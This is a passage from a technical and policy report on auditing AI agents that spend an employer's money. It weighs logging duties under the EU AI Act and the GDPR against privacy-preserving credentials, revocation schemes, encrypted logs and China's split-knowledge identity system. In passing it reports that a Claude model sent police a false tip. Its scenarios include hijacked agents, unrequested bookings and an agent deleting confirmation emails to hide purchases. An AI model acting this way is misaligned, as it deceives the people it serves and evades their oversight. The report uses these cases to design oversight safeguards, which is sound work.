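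This wording matters to an employer that has chosen not to see what its agents do. If the host keeps the logs and gives the employer no access, the employer may have no logs to keep. If the host also developed the agent, Article 19 would require the host to keep them. But if the host did not develop the agent, the developer may have no logs, and neither article clearly requires the host to keep them. It is also unclear whether a contractual right to request logs counts as control. The July 2026 amendment to the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which may settle the question.

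An employer with no logs would still have other duties under Article 26. It must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, suspend its use if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents immediately. Somebody would therefore have to watch the agents on the employer's behalf, even if the employer never saw an individual booking.

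None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendment left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged, according to the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

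The employer's assistants may never fall under these rules, since booking trains and appointments is probably not a high-risk use. But Annex III lists monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour, so an employer that used an AI system to assess its staff from the agents' logs could become subject to the high-risk duties.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk, and the amended AI Act does not affect it. The GDPR binds whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and places some duties on companies that process the data for them. In the example, the employer and the host would probably both have obligations.

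| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems, through the design | Automatic recording of events | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep logs under their control for at least six months | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep logs under their control for at least six months | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
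| GDPR, data minimisation | Whoever decides why and how to process personal data | Use only the personal data necessary for the purpose | Now |
| GDPR, storage limitation | Whoever decides why and how to process personal data | Keep data that identify people no longer than necessary | Now |

These rules are in tension but don't directly contradict each other. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, unless data protection law sets a different period, while data minimisation limits what the logs contain. An employer could keep prices, times and approvals for six months without ever recording the name of a clinic. Medical appointments need particular care because the GDPR gives health data extra protection. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between detailed records and data minimisation but don't say how to resolve it.

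For assistants that are not high-risk, the AI Act sets no minimum retention period, so the employer has to justify its own. The time in which staff or sellers can dispute a purchase would be a sensible starting point. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems or that anybody knows how to retrieve the logs.

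Deletion is awkward in a log designed so that nobody can remove anything. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues stores the content of each event separately from the chain of hashes, so a host could delete the content when the retention period ended without breaking the chain. The chain would still contain the time of each event and the name of the tool the agent used. If that tool was a psychiatric clinic's booking system, its name would be the most sensitive fact in the record, and it would remain after the content was deleted.

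## Where private revocation gets in an auditor's way

An auditor who doubts the host's log needs an independent record to compare it with. When services ask the employer's server whether a credential is still valid, the server builds up such a record in the process. Private revocation deliberately prevents this. In general, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), the traceability that audits need also lets people track an agent across services and compile a profile of its user. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports the views of 30 experts who met in Valencia in March 2026, calls this a paradox. How much private revocation hinders an auditor depends on which privacy properties the scheme has.

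### No second record of use

Suppose the host's log lists 448 purchases by one agent over the 90 days. If every service had asked the employer's server about the credential, the server might have received 450 requests. The auditor would then know roughly when the two missing purchases took place and which services to ask about them. The comparison would be rough, because a request doesn't show what the agent bought and some services check twice. But neither the agent nor the host could have deleted the requests from the employer's server.

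With unobservable verification, the employer receives no requests. An auditor can use the payment company's records instead to check purchases, but not actions that involve no payment. For example, the Claude model that sent the police a false tip in July 2026 paid nothing to do so. In such a case, only the recipient has an independent record, and the auditor may not know that the agent sent anything.

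### Patterns spread over several services

Suppose the employer requires approval for non-refundable purchases above 500 euros, and an agent books eight non-refundable stays at different hotels for 480 euros each. Each hotel sees an ordinary purchase. If the hotels' records contained the same identifier, an auditor could quickly add up the eight bookings and find that one agent had spent 3,840 euros without approval. If the presentations are unlinkable, the records look the same as if eight agents had each booked one room.

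With zkRevoke, the employer knows every seed, so it could still match the eight presentations to one agent if an auditor collected them. The auditor would need help from both the hotels and the employer, and somebody would first have to suspect a pattern.

Unlinkability also prevents a hotel from keeping a deny list, a list of visitors it refuses to serve. Suppose an agent reserves and cancels 30 rooms at one hotel in a week. If it uses a new one-day token each day and hides its other identifying details, the hotel cannot recognise it the next morning. The hotel could refuse every agent whose credential comes from this employer, but that would also turn away the employer's other 999 agents. It could also send the employer a presentation and ask it to revoke the credential, but the agent would then lose access everywhere, including at the clinic.

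### Services that never hear of misconduct

Suppose a hotel accepts a one-day token on day 3 for a stay on day 40. On day 12, the provider discovers that an attacker has controlled the agent since day 2, and the employer revokes the credential. With an ordinary status list, the hotel could check the credential again before the guest arrived. Untraceability prevents this later check, because the hotel has no token for any day after day 3. The hotel will hold the room for the attacker, and its auditors will not know that the booking should be reviewed.

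An ordinary revocation list would not help an auditor much either, because a 1 in the list shows that the employer has revoked the credential, but not whether the agent misbehaved or the employee resigned.

A recall notice would be more useful. The employer knows the agent's seed, so it could publish the tokens for days 2 to 12 with a warning. Any service that had kept a matching token would then know to review what the agent did there. zkRevoke's tokens would allow this, but it has no procedure for it. The notice would also reach a clinic that the agent had used on day 9, and if the employer published the tokens as a group, the hotel and the clinic could work out that they had dealt with the same agent.

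### What a service can still prove

With private revocation, a service can still prove that an agent had permission at the time of a purchase. Suppose the employer claims in month four that the agent had no right to book a hotel room on day 3. The hotel has kept the agent's presentation, the challenge the hotel sent and the revocation list for that day. An auditor can check the proof against the employer's public key, confirm that the credential had not expired, and search the list for the token. If the token isn't there, the credential was valid under that day's list.

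The auditor doesn't need help from the agent, the host or the employer. A later revocation doesn't change the result, because it doesn't alter the list for day 3. A token and its proof need only 196 bytes of storage, and the lists for all 90 days would take up less than 3 megabytes. If the employer publishes only a hash of each list on the blockchain, the hotel should keep its own copy of the full list, since the employer might delete the original.

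This is good evidence against the employer, because the hotel never had the seed or signature and could not have made the presentation. It is weaker evidence about what the agent bought, because the challenge in zkRevoke is only a random number. A dishonest hotel could attach a presentation from a 90-euro booking to a 3,000-euro invoice for the same day. To prevent this, the hotel could use a hash of the booking terms and a random number as the challenge, and the wallet could check the terms before answering. The proof would then be valid only for that booking. Manimaran and colleagues do not propose this, but their proof would not need to change.

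In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese national identity system for agents in which services store the presentations they have verified, for use in audits or legal action. They call the actions that leave such a record the accountability surface. A hotel that asks for a presentation only at payment can prove that the agent had permission to pay, but not that the same agent later changed the dates. Asking for one with every request would give an auditor more evidence and make revocation take effect sooner, but it would also give the hotel a more detailed record of the agent's activity.

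### How a blind deployer would know when to revoke

A more serious objection to private revocation is that an employer that can't see what its agents are doing may not know when to revoke their permissions. It will hear about a resignation or a security flaw at the provider in other ways, but it may not hear about an agent's misconduct, which is one of the main reasons to revoke an AI agent's permissions. According to Jenkins and colleagues, effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. Private revocation leaves the employer with the power and the authority but takes away much of the information.

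An employer that sees only a monthly total could take 30 days to notice a problem, and an agent making five purchases a day would have made 150 by then. Reducing the revocation delay from a day to 41 seconds would shorten the time between the start of the problem and the agent's revocation by only about 3 per cent. If the employer can't find out why one employee's total is unusually high, it may also wrongly revoke the agent of somebody who simply had an expensive month.

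This is a convincing objection to giving the employer only totals, but it doesn't mean the employer has to see every purchase. Nobody would read 5,000 purchases a day, and somebody else could look for problems and send the employer only the number of the agent to revoke. The table shows how four safeguards would work in four cases.

| What goes wrong | Would a service report it? | Would the host raise an alert? | Would a limit stop it? | Would the employee notice? |
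|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a 3,000-euro stay that nobody asked for | Probably not | Yes, if it compares purchases with requests | A limit per purchase would; a 5,000-euro total would not | Yes, on reading the confirmation |
| The employee has the agent book eight private stays at 480 euros | No | Perhaps | No | The employee already knows |
| The agent keeps messaging a psychiatrist's office | Yes | Yes, if it monitors messages | Only a limit on messages | Only if the office contacts the employee |
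| A thief uses a copy of the credential | Only if the thief behaves oddly | No | The payment company could cap the loss | Only if the confirmations reach the employee |

Services are most likely to report problems that affect them. The psychiatrist's office would complain about the messages, but the hotel has received its 3,000 euros and has little reason to complain. A complaint sent to the employer would reveal that the employee had dealt with a psychiatrist. The office could instead complain to the provider, whose wallet has the seed and can identify the agent from its token. The provider would then tell the employer which agent to revoke, but not who had complained.

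The host is in the best position to find problems, since it can see all eight hotel bookings and compare them with what the employee asked for. But it can't see a thief using a stolen credential on another machine, and it may be reluctant to report its own mistakes because an alert could cost it money. Frequent false alarms, like those in the Aegis tests, would also be a problem, so the host should pause a suspicious purchase and ask the employee about it instead of having the employer revoke the agent's permissions each time.

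A limit works even if nobody notices a problem. If the wallet had held every purchase above 500 euros for approval, the agent could not have booked the 3,000-euro stay. The eight smaller bookings would have gone through, because each was below 500 euros and together they came to less than 5,000. A thief who has copied the credential can bypass the wallet, so the payment company has to enforce the overall limit.

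The employee is often the only person who knows whether a purchase was wanted. An agent that manages the employee's email could delete the confirmations, so the wallet should send them some other way. But the employee would still receive about 450 over the 90 days and would probably skim most of them. In zkRevoke, the employee also has to ask the employer to revoke the credential.

The safeguards are weakest when the employee is the one misusing the money. No service has lost anything, the purchases are within the limits, and the provider would have to report its own user. An employer that worries about this kind of misuse needs a record of purchases that it can read when it has grounds for suspicion, even if it normally can't.

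### Tying every agent to a known sponsor

Many companies that sell identity software would avoid these problems by identifying every agent. He and colleagues name Okta, Ping Identity, Descope and authID as examples, and say the industry treats "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. This means an organisation registers each agent, links it to a verified person or organisation that sponsors it, and continuously logs what it does. Ping Identity describes identity as the common basis for holding both humans and agents accountable.

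The case for this position is that agents take few resources to create, act with little supervision and work across many organisations, so it is easy to lose track of who is responsible for them. With a sponsor and a continuous log, the employer in the example would have a record to compare with the host's. It could see the eight bookings together and warn the hotels about a hijacked agent, but it would also know about every medical appointment.

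He and colleagues agree that somebody must be answerable for an agent, but argue that logging alone does not ensure this. A hotel could have a perfect record of how an agent defrauded it and still not know whom to sue. Damaging the agent's reputation would not compensate the hotel, and preventive limits will always miss some cases. They therefore want a reliable way to trace fraud, negligence and breach of contract to a legally responsible person.

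They don't think services need to know who that person is, and would keep the identity sealed until a legal authority demands it. They acknowledge that the victim then can't find out privately who was responsible. That is a significant drawback when the loss is small, since a hotel that has lost 200 euros may not think a legal case is worthwhile.

### Admitting agents anonymously

The argument for the opposite position is that websites could do harm if they could identify every automated visitor. Rescorla and Barnes (2026) give three examples in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, an early proposal submitted to the IETF in April. Government sites might block bots that track law enforcement, employment or housing sites might block bots that test for discrimination, and shops might block bots that compare prices. People would also no longer be able to use automated tools to read the web anonymously.

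Their system lets a site limit how much each bot does without finding out which bot it is. In the July version, it works as follows:

1. An organisation called an anchor checks the bot's operator against a published policy, for example that it is a registered company or has paid 100 dollars. It then signs an endorsement.
2. The bot gives a site a zero-knowledge proof that it has an endorsement from this anchor. The proof includes a number tied to the site and the current time window, so the site can tell if a bot tries to use the same endorsement twice in that window.
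3. The site gives the bot a credential for a fixed number of requests. The bot can use them without the site being able to link one request to another.

The provider of the assistant agents could be their anchor, and a hotel could allow each agent 50 requests a day. The hotel would know that an agent came from this provider, but not which of the 1,000 agents it was.

Rescorla and Barnes state that their system does not support allow lists, deny lists or auditing of bot behaviour. They chose these limits so that sites could not easily discriminate against individual bots. They acknowledge that some misuse becomes harder to manage. Two bots that visit different sites can pool their allowances, and if registration is cheap, one operator can obtain many credentials. Patterns such as credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries stolen passwords on many accounts, also become harder to detect.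 The anchor has to judge whether a bot is trustworthy, but the system gives it no information about what the bot does after the endorsement.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes a similar design, but starts from a problem websites face. A site that blocks an entire AI platform because of one malicious user also blocks all the honest ones. Cloudflare, whose network protects many sites from attacks, proposes anonymous rate-limited credentials, with the AI platform vouching for its users. An agent can present one credential up to a fixed number of times, and nobody can link the presentations. The server needs about 1.35 milliseconds to issue a credential for 1,000 presentations.

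The main drawback, which Cloudflare acknowledges, is that nobody can revoke such a credential, so a malicious user can make all 1,000 requests. One remedy is to require a single-use token with each request and give the agent a new token only if the request was acceptable. But the agent can then make only one request at a time, and losing the token at one site shuts it out of all the others that accept the credential. The site also has to decide from a single request whether to replace the token, although an attack may become apparent only after many.

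Cloudflare's other remedy is a credential with a hidden balance, from which the site can deduct more for suspicious requests. Suppose a hotel gives each agent 20 credits and deducts one for a search and six for a failed login. An agent that makes two searches and then guesses three wrong passwords will run out. The hotel has stopped the attack without identifying the agent or keeping a history of its visits.

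But if an auditor asks the following week which agent tried to break in, the hotel won't know, although it knows what the agent did. The employer knows which agents it has authorised but not what they did, so it won't learn that it should revoke this one. The agent could lose access to the hotel's website and still be authorised to spend the employer's money everywhere else.

Constantin (2026), in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, reports that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are also developing a related system, called PACT, for ordinary browsing. As Mozilla describes the design, an agent could use its user's credentials, so that the user would lose access if the agent misbehaved, or the agent's operator could vouch for it.

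PACT would also keep sites from seeing which organisation vouched for a visitor, so a site could not easily tell if an organisation was vouching carelessly. Mozilla suggests collecting encrypted reports that show only the total abuse by each organisation's users. An auditor could then learn that a provider's agents cause an unusual amount of abuse, but not which agent to investigate.

### What the two sides disagree about

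Both sides accept that somebody should be accountable for what agents do. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, set out to map the disagreements in an IETF working group and found that allow and deny lists were controversial but auditing bots' behaviour was not. The draft never had formal standing and expired in October 2026. An audit need not identify a particular bot, although people acting on the results may want to know which one it was. The disagreement is mainly about how much power sites should have over individual bots.

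Supporters of stricter control point to the growing volume of AI traffic. Opponents worry that sites will shut out accessibility tools and personal agents, or that new companies will struggle to get their bots accepted. Some also see bots as a check on powerful sites, though Nottingham notes that some bots are powerful themselves.

The two sides also have different activities in mind. Rescorla and Barnes's examples involve reading information on websites, while He and colleagues are concerned with fraud and broken contracts. An assistant agent may both read websites and make contracts. When it compares hotel prices, the hotel needs protection from excessive traffic but has little reason to know whose agent it is. When it books a 3,000-euro stay, the hotel needs someone who will pay and whom it can sue.

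In zkRevoke, the sponsor can be the employer, because every proof shows the employer's public key. The hotel then knows who sponsors the agent, even if the credential doesn't reveal which employee's agent made the booking. Private revocation is compatible with identifying the sponsor, but not with letting the sponsor continuously log the agent's activity. An agent could use an anonymous credential to look for a room and its delegation credential to pay for it.

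Deny lists may also allow a compromise. Cloudflare complains in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that servers see only the intermediary and not the user behind an agent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a "Hashed User ID" now lets a website restrict a single user of a shared agent. If each site received a different identifier for the same account, a hotel could ban the agent that cancelled 30 rooms but couldn't compare its records with a clinic's. An auditor would still have trouble finding the eight bookings at eight hotels. If every site received the same identifier, the auditor could find them easily, but the hotel and the clinic could also discover that they had the same customer.

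## Logs that stay closed until there is cause to open them

An employer that suspects misuse of its money needs to read only a few of the records of what an agent did. Several designs therefore record an agent's actions but restrict who can read the records. Jenkins and colleagues propose that such designs should let developers, deployers, regulators, affected users and courts each answer the questions they are entitled to ask, without seeing irrelevant personal information. In the dispute over the 3,000-euro hotel stay, the employer may reasonably ask whether anybody approved the booking, but it doesn't need to know that the agent paid a psychiatrist the same afternoon.

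| Design | Who writes the record | Who can open it | What prompts an opening | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log encrypted to the user | The user's device and a log service together | The user | The user suspects misuse | The user is the one misusing the account |
| Log with several key-holders | The host | An agreed number of key-holders together | A request that enough of them accept | Too few respond, or too many collude |
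| Encrypted log with published hashes | The host | The host, one event at a time | An audit | The host refuses, or never recorded the event |
| Proof that an action met a rule | The agent's wallet | Nobody | Nothing, since anyone can check the proof | Nobody wrote the right rule in advance |
| Name split between two agencies | The services | A legal authority | A legal order to each agency | The state orders both without good cause |
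| Tokens for chosen days | The services | An independent keeper of the seed | Suspicion about particular days | The services kept nothing, or the keeper misuses the seed |

### Logs that only the user can read

A thief who copies a user's login keys may use them for months before the user notices. *Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (Dauterman, Lin and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with Larch, a login system that requires a log service to take part in every login. For logins that use a signing key, the user's device holds one part of the key and the log service holds the other, so neither can log in alone. Before helping to sign, the log service requires an encrypted record of the website's name and a zero-knowledge proof that the record names the right website. Only the user can decrypt the record.

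The log service's operator can see when the user logs in, but not to which website. A thief who has stolen everything on the user's device can't log in without leaving a record. Websites don't have to change anything. A login of this kind took about 150 milliseconds in the researchers' tests.

The same idea could work for the assistant agents if each signed its purchases with a key split between its wallet and an independent log service. An attacker who took over the wallet could still buy things, but the employee would later find every purchase in the log. The service's operator would see how often the agent was active, and no agent could buy anything while the service was down.

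This protects the employee from a thief, but the employer is still exposed if the employee misuses the agent. An employee who has had the agent book eight private stays at 480 euros each won't volunteer to decrypt the evidence, and might claim to have lost the key.

### Keys held by several people

The employer could instead require that several people act together to open a record. A method from 1979 called secret sharing can divide a key among, for example, three holders so that any two of them can recover it. Suppose the key is the number 17. Whoever sets up the system picks a second number at random, say 5, and draws the line y = 17 + 5x. The staff council receives the line's height at x = 1, which is 22, an outside auditor receives the height at x = 2, which is 27, and an arbitrator receives the height at x = 3, which is 32.

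Any two of them can work out the line and find its starting height, 17. The council and the auditor, for instance, subtract 22 from 27 to get the slope, 5, and then subtract 5 from 22 to get 17. One holder knows only one point, and lines through that point can start at any height. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

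Anyone who reassembles the key can keep a copy and read every other record it protects. To prevent this, each record needs its own key, or the encryption must let the holders jointly decrypt one record without revealing their shares of the key.

Joint opening is much older than Larch. He et al. trace it to 2001 research on anonymous credentials and to a 2006 design in which only a law enforcement agency learns who misused an anonymous network. Their own system, a national identity layer for agents in China, doesn't use joint opening, but they concede that joint cryptographic control resists abuse better because nobody can open a record unless enough key-holders take part.

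They also point out its drawbacks. Somebody has to replace lost keys and change old ones across several institutions, and a legitimate opening fails if too few key holders are available. At national scale, the holders would in practice still be state appointees, so their independence would depend on the institutions rather than on mathematics. On a smaller scale, if the employer chooses and pays all three holders, two of them may find it hard to refuse a request from the personnel department.

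### One key for each event

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder for agents that publishes fingerprints of its log on a blockchain and can also encrypt the contents of each event. The host uses a master secret to derive a key for each batch of events, then uses the batch key to derive a key for each event. The derivation can't be reversed, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive those three keys without being able to calculate any others.

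For the hotel stay, the auditor would proceed as follows:

1. The host supplies the encrypted event, its key and its entry in the log.
2. The auditor decrypts the event, hashes the text and checks that the result matches the hash in the entry.
3. The auditor hashes the entry and combines the result, step by step, with seven other hashes from the same batch of 100 and then with the previous batch's fingerprint.
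4. If the final result matches the fingerprint on the blockchain, nobody has altered the event since its publication.

The seven extra hashes take up only 224 bytes and reveal nothing readable about the other 99 events. An auditor without the key can still do the last two steps to confirm that a sealed event is authentic before anyone decides whether to open it.

The host decides whether to hand over a key, so Bindschaedler and colleagues describe this as disclosure under a cooperative audit. The blockchain proves that the host committed to some text, but it can't supply the text or the key. They note that the parties need a separate agreement on where to store the encrypted events and when to disclose them. It would make sense for the employer to add to that agreement that the host pays for any disputed booking it refuses to open.

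A court order could also open the records of too many events, because anyone who obtains a batch key can calculate the keys of all the events in that batch. If the host pools the purchases of 1,000 agents to fill batches quickly, one batch key could expose purchases by up to 100 employees. The host could prevent this by using a different master secret for each employee, and could still combine everyone's entries into the same published fingerprint.

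The recorder also lacks Larch's strongest feature, which is that a login can't succeed unless the log service takes part. If faulty or hostile software bypasses the recorder, an agent can act without it. The host can also read everything, because it holds the master secret.

In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the host's software signs a hash of each message instead of keeping an encrypted copy. A record stays closed until someone produces the original message. If the hotel shows the auditor a message accepting the non-refundable rate, and its hash matches the signed one, the message came from the host's software. If nobody kept the message, it can't be recovered from the hash. The signature is also only as reliable as the software, which could sign a message the agent never wrote.

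The employer could identify a short, predictable message, such as a standard appointment request, by hashing every likely version and looking for a match, unless the software adds a random number to the message before hashing it. The same is true of the hashed claims in a zkRevoke credential.

The paper also describes a way to prevent false claims about who delegated work to whom. When one company's agent delegates work to another's, both companies sign a record of the delegation. For example, a booking agent's host can't falsely name an employee's assistant as its client, even if it controls all the booking agent's keys. In a test with two cooperating agents, the checks accepted all 30 genuine tasks and rejected a claim signed only with the key of the agent receiving the work. Tasks took an average of 813 milliseconds with this evidence and 771 without it.

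### Proving that an action met a rule

An auditor who only wants to know whether an agent kept to a rule may not need to open anything. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, define a zero-knowledge proof that a particular request satisfied a particular policy. The proof establishes that:

1. the request came from the agent with this identifier;
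2. the request matches a published hash;
3. the circumstances, such as the state of the account, match another published hash;
4. the request, the circumstances and the agent's private attributes together satisfy the policy.

The auditor sees the identifier, the two hashes, the policy's version, a time and a one-time number that prevents reuse, but not the details of the request. Suppose the policy requires the employee's approval for non-refundable purchases above 500 euros. The wallet could attach a proof to each of the agent's 450 purchases, and an auditor could check every proof without learning any prices or sellers.

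Such a policy must be a fixed rule that always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Its identifier is a hash of its code and version number, so nobody can later substitute a more lenient rule. But the eight hotel stays at 480 euros would all pass. To catch them, the employer would have needed a rule about total spending and proofs that carried a running total from one purchase to the next.

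An auditor can't use an old proof to answer a new question. If the host has also kept the encrypted events, it could in principle make a new proof about them, such as one showing that the agent spent less than 1,000 euros on hotels in any one week. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave such proofs to future work. Keeping sealed records alongside the proofs seems wise, since people often discover which rule they needed only after an incident.

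A proof also can't correct a false input. If the agent labels a spa weekend as a medical appointment, it can still prove that the purchase was labelled "medical". The proof doesn't show what happened next, either. The wallet could prove that a 300-euro request was acceptable, and faulty software could then send 3,000 euros. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández distinguish evidence of who an agent is, evidence that its request was allowed and evidence of what it did. They describe connecting the last two as a central open problem.

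The prototype uses Groth16, the same proof system as zkRevoke, but covers only part of the design. It leaves out the hash of the circumstances. It also calculates the agent's identifier directly from the agent's secret key, so the identifier would be the same every time, and a hotel and a clinic could use it to link their records. The paper lists zk-MCP as a related system, which applies zero-knowledge proofs to auditing messages between agents.

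### Two agencies that each hold half of a name

The Chinese system leaves the records with the services but hides whom they concern, using a method that He and colleagues call split-knowledge binding. One government agency knows who a person is but not which agents that person has. Another knows which agents belong to the same person but not who that person is. A reference number connects the two pieces of information.

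| Party | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's name and reference number | The person's agents |
| State Information Center | The reference number and the agents registered under it | The person's name |
| China Internet Network Information Center | Each agent's address and public key | The reference number and the name |
| Services | The agent's identifier and what it asked them to do | The reference number and the name |

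To register, a person opens the State Information Center's application, which passes them to the ministry's identity service. The ministry checks the person's identity, including their face, and returns only a confirmation and the reference number. The State Information Center always gets the same number for that person, but any other organisation would get a different one, so organisations can't use it to match their files. The State Information Center then gives the person a digital identifier, and they don't have to go through the check again.

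The person registers each new agent's public key, and the State Information Center issues a credential certifying that a verified person stands behind that agent. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it makes a fresh presentation from this credential. The service checks the presentation and stores it.

Suppose an agent defrauds a hotel, and the hotel persuades a legal authority to trace the person behind the agent. The authority orders the State Information Center to reveal the agent's reference number, and then orders the ministry to reveal the name for that number. Only the legal authority learns both which agent and which person the number belongs to.

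The system does not fully suit the employer's agents. He et al. assume that an agent runs on equipment controlled by the person or company responsible for it, but an outside provider hosts the employer's agents. If the employer registered them, a trace would end with the employer, because another agency verifies companies instead of the ministry. The hotel would know whom to sue but not which employee was involved. If each employee registered an agent, the trace would lead to the employee, but the employer would have to start legal proceedings to find out who had used its money to book a room.

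### The accountability surface

A trace has to start from a stored record. In the framework of He and colleagues, the designer chooses how many of an agent's actions leave a record and so belong to the accountability surface. Suppose an agent connects to a hotel's system, makes 20 searches, books a room and later changes the dates, all in one session. With one record per session, the hotel can prove only that the agent connected. With one record per call, it can have 22 records, or two if it asks for accountability only for making or changing a booking. The agent could also sign every message, which would tie the agent to each message's exact wording.

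The Chinese system creates a record for each call, but only at services that require one. A service that doesn't need accountability can accept calls without a credential presentation.

Each agent has one public identifier that never changes, so a hotel and a clinic can combine their records into a history of everything the agent did with them. He et al. acknowledge that the contents of such a history may identify the agent's owner. An agent that books appointments for one household reveals whose it is, even if the agencies keep the owner's name secret. Services don't see the owner's own identifier, so a service that recognises one agent's owner can't identify that person's other agents from that alone.

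The State Information Center can connect those agents because they all share one reference number. A different number for each agent would prevent this but make it harder to revoke or trace all of a person's agents together.

Sometimes the records can't identify who was responsible. Sub-agents that use the same connecting software as their parent also use its key, so a record can't show which of them acted. A fraudster could pay somebody to pass the identity check and then register any number of agents in that person's name. Even a perfect trace would then identify the person who was paid instead of the fraudster. An agent can also cause harm outside the system, where it leaves no verified record.

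### Who can force the two halves together

Both agencies belong to the same state. He and colleagues write that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both, and that "the architecture does not, and cannot, prevent this". Policy requires each agency to wait for a valid legal order, but no technical barrier stops an improper request, and neither agency tells the person about a trace.

Because of the split, a thief or a curious official at one agency can get names or agents, but not both. A trace also takes two separate orders, each of which can leave a record. But the two agencies keep separate logs, and no oversight body can currently combine them to see a complete trace, because it would then hold both the names and the agents. He and colleagues suggest three safeguards that are not part of the system: an independent body with the power to demand both logs, regular reviews of who may order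 a trace and for what purpose, and published statistics.

The power to revoke raises the same concerns. The State Information Center can cut off all of a person's agents, without knowing who the person is, if an authorised government agency formally requests it. He et al. say it is not yet settled which agencies may make such a request or how the person could appeal.

They describe the harshest interpretation of their system as "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They reply that registration is currently voluntary, that no business ever sees a name, and that such a design is defensible only where courts credibly restrain the authorities. They decline to say whether China meets that condition. The first author runs a company that co-developed the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it, and most of the others work for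 institutions that run it, so outside scrutiny would be valuable. Still, they are unusually candid about the weaknesses for people writing about a system they built.

The protection is strong for people who mainly want to keep hotels and employers from learning their names. It does little for someone who fears the state, such as a journalist whose agent contacts sources, because the authorities can still identify them after some extra paperwork. Joint cryptographic control would be safer, but the designers say it would have required rebuilding the national identity service, which already returned reference numbers instead of names.

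### Whether the Chinese system has opened

He and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the system was built, in internal testing and due to open to the public in the third quarter. As of early December, there appears to be no public report that it opened, though it may have done so late or without an announcement. They also promised a later version of the paper with figures on use, misuse and the number of traces, and warned that zero traces could simply mean few people were using the system.

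Other Chinese identity schemes for agents started during those months and are easy to confuse with this one. In July, officials in Beijing presented seven national guidance standards for connecting agents and issued the first identity codes, more than 2,000 in all, according to 央视新闻's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's news service. On 18 September, a centre for registering agents and checking their identities began trial operation in Xiamen, the second city, after Beijing, to have one. 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026), a local newspaper report, quotes officials from a government-backed telecommunications research academy on the project.

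The third scheme is the easiest to mistake for the system that He and colleagues describe, because the two share a partner. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) reports that in October the China Internet Network Information Center and the cloud company Alibaba Cloud launched a platform that gives agents "digital passports". The platform relies on internet domain names, certificates and a public log of registrations that nobody can alter. None of the three reports mentions two agencies that each hold half of a person's identity, so none of these launches is evidence that the split-knowledge system has opened.

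### Opening three days out of ninety

The Chinese system can reveal who is behind an agent, but it can't open only part of the agent's history. zkRevoke's tokens could make that possible. Manimaran and colleagues don't propose using them for audits, so the following procedure is an inference from their design.

Suppose the employer uses one-minute epochs and has good reason to suspect one agent's activity on days 18 to 20. An independent organisation, the keeper, holds the agent's seed. The opening could work like this:

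1. The auditor gives the keeper the agent's number, the three days and the reason for the request.
2. The keeper hashes the seed with the number of each minute in those days. This produces 3 × 1,440 = 4,320 tokens, which at 32 bytes each take up about 138 kilobytes.
3. The auditor sends the tokens to the services that may be involved.
4. Each service searches its stored presentations and returns any that match, along with its own record of what the agent did.

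If the agent booked the eight 480-euro stays on those days, eight hotels would each find a match, and the auditor could add them up. A one-off clinic visit on day 9 would stay hidden, because the auditor can't calculate that day's tokens from the ones for days 18 to 20. The auditor could also keep medical appointments on the suspect days private by sending the tokens only to hotels.

With the seed, the auditor could calculate all 129,600 tokens for the 90 days and, with the services' help, link everything the agent did. The keeper should therefore never hand over the seed, even though sending one number would be simpler than sending 4,320 tokens.

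The auditor needs some assurance that the tokens belong to the right agent. If the keeper also has the issuer's signature, it can make ordinary zkRevoke proofs for the past epochs, with the auditor as the verifier. At 32 tokens per proof, 135 proofs would cover the three days. They would total about 22 kilobytes and need perhaps 14 seconds of computing time.

The matches would also provide an independent check on the host's log. If a match is missing from the log, the host could have failed to record an action, or a thief could have used a copy of the credential, which produces the same tokens as the original.

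#### What could widen the opening

A long verification period can undo the time limit. Suppose the employer uses daily epochs, and on day 3 the agent gave a physiotherapy clinic tokens for days 3 to 30. The clinic's presentation would match the auditor's token for day 18, even if the agent did nothing there that day. If the clinic returned the whole presentation, the auditor would have the agent's tokens for 28 days instead of the intended three, and could use them to search other services' records.

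The clinic should therefore return only the matching token and its proof. This works if each token has its own proof. If one proof covers several tokens, the auditor needs all of them to check it. With one-minute epochs and 32 consecutive tokens per proof, the extra tokens cover only about half an hour, but with daily epochs they would cover a month. Short verification periods limit both what services can learn and what an audit reveals.

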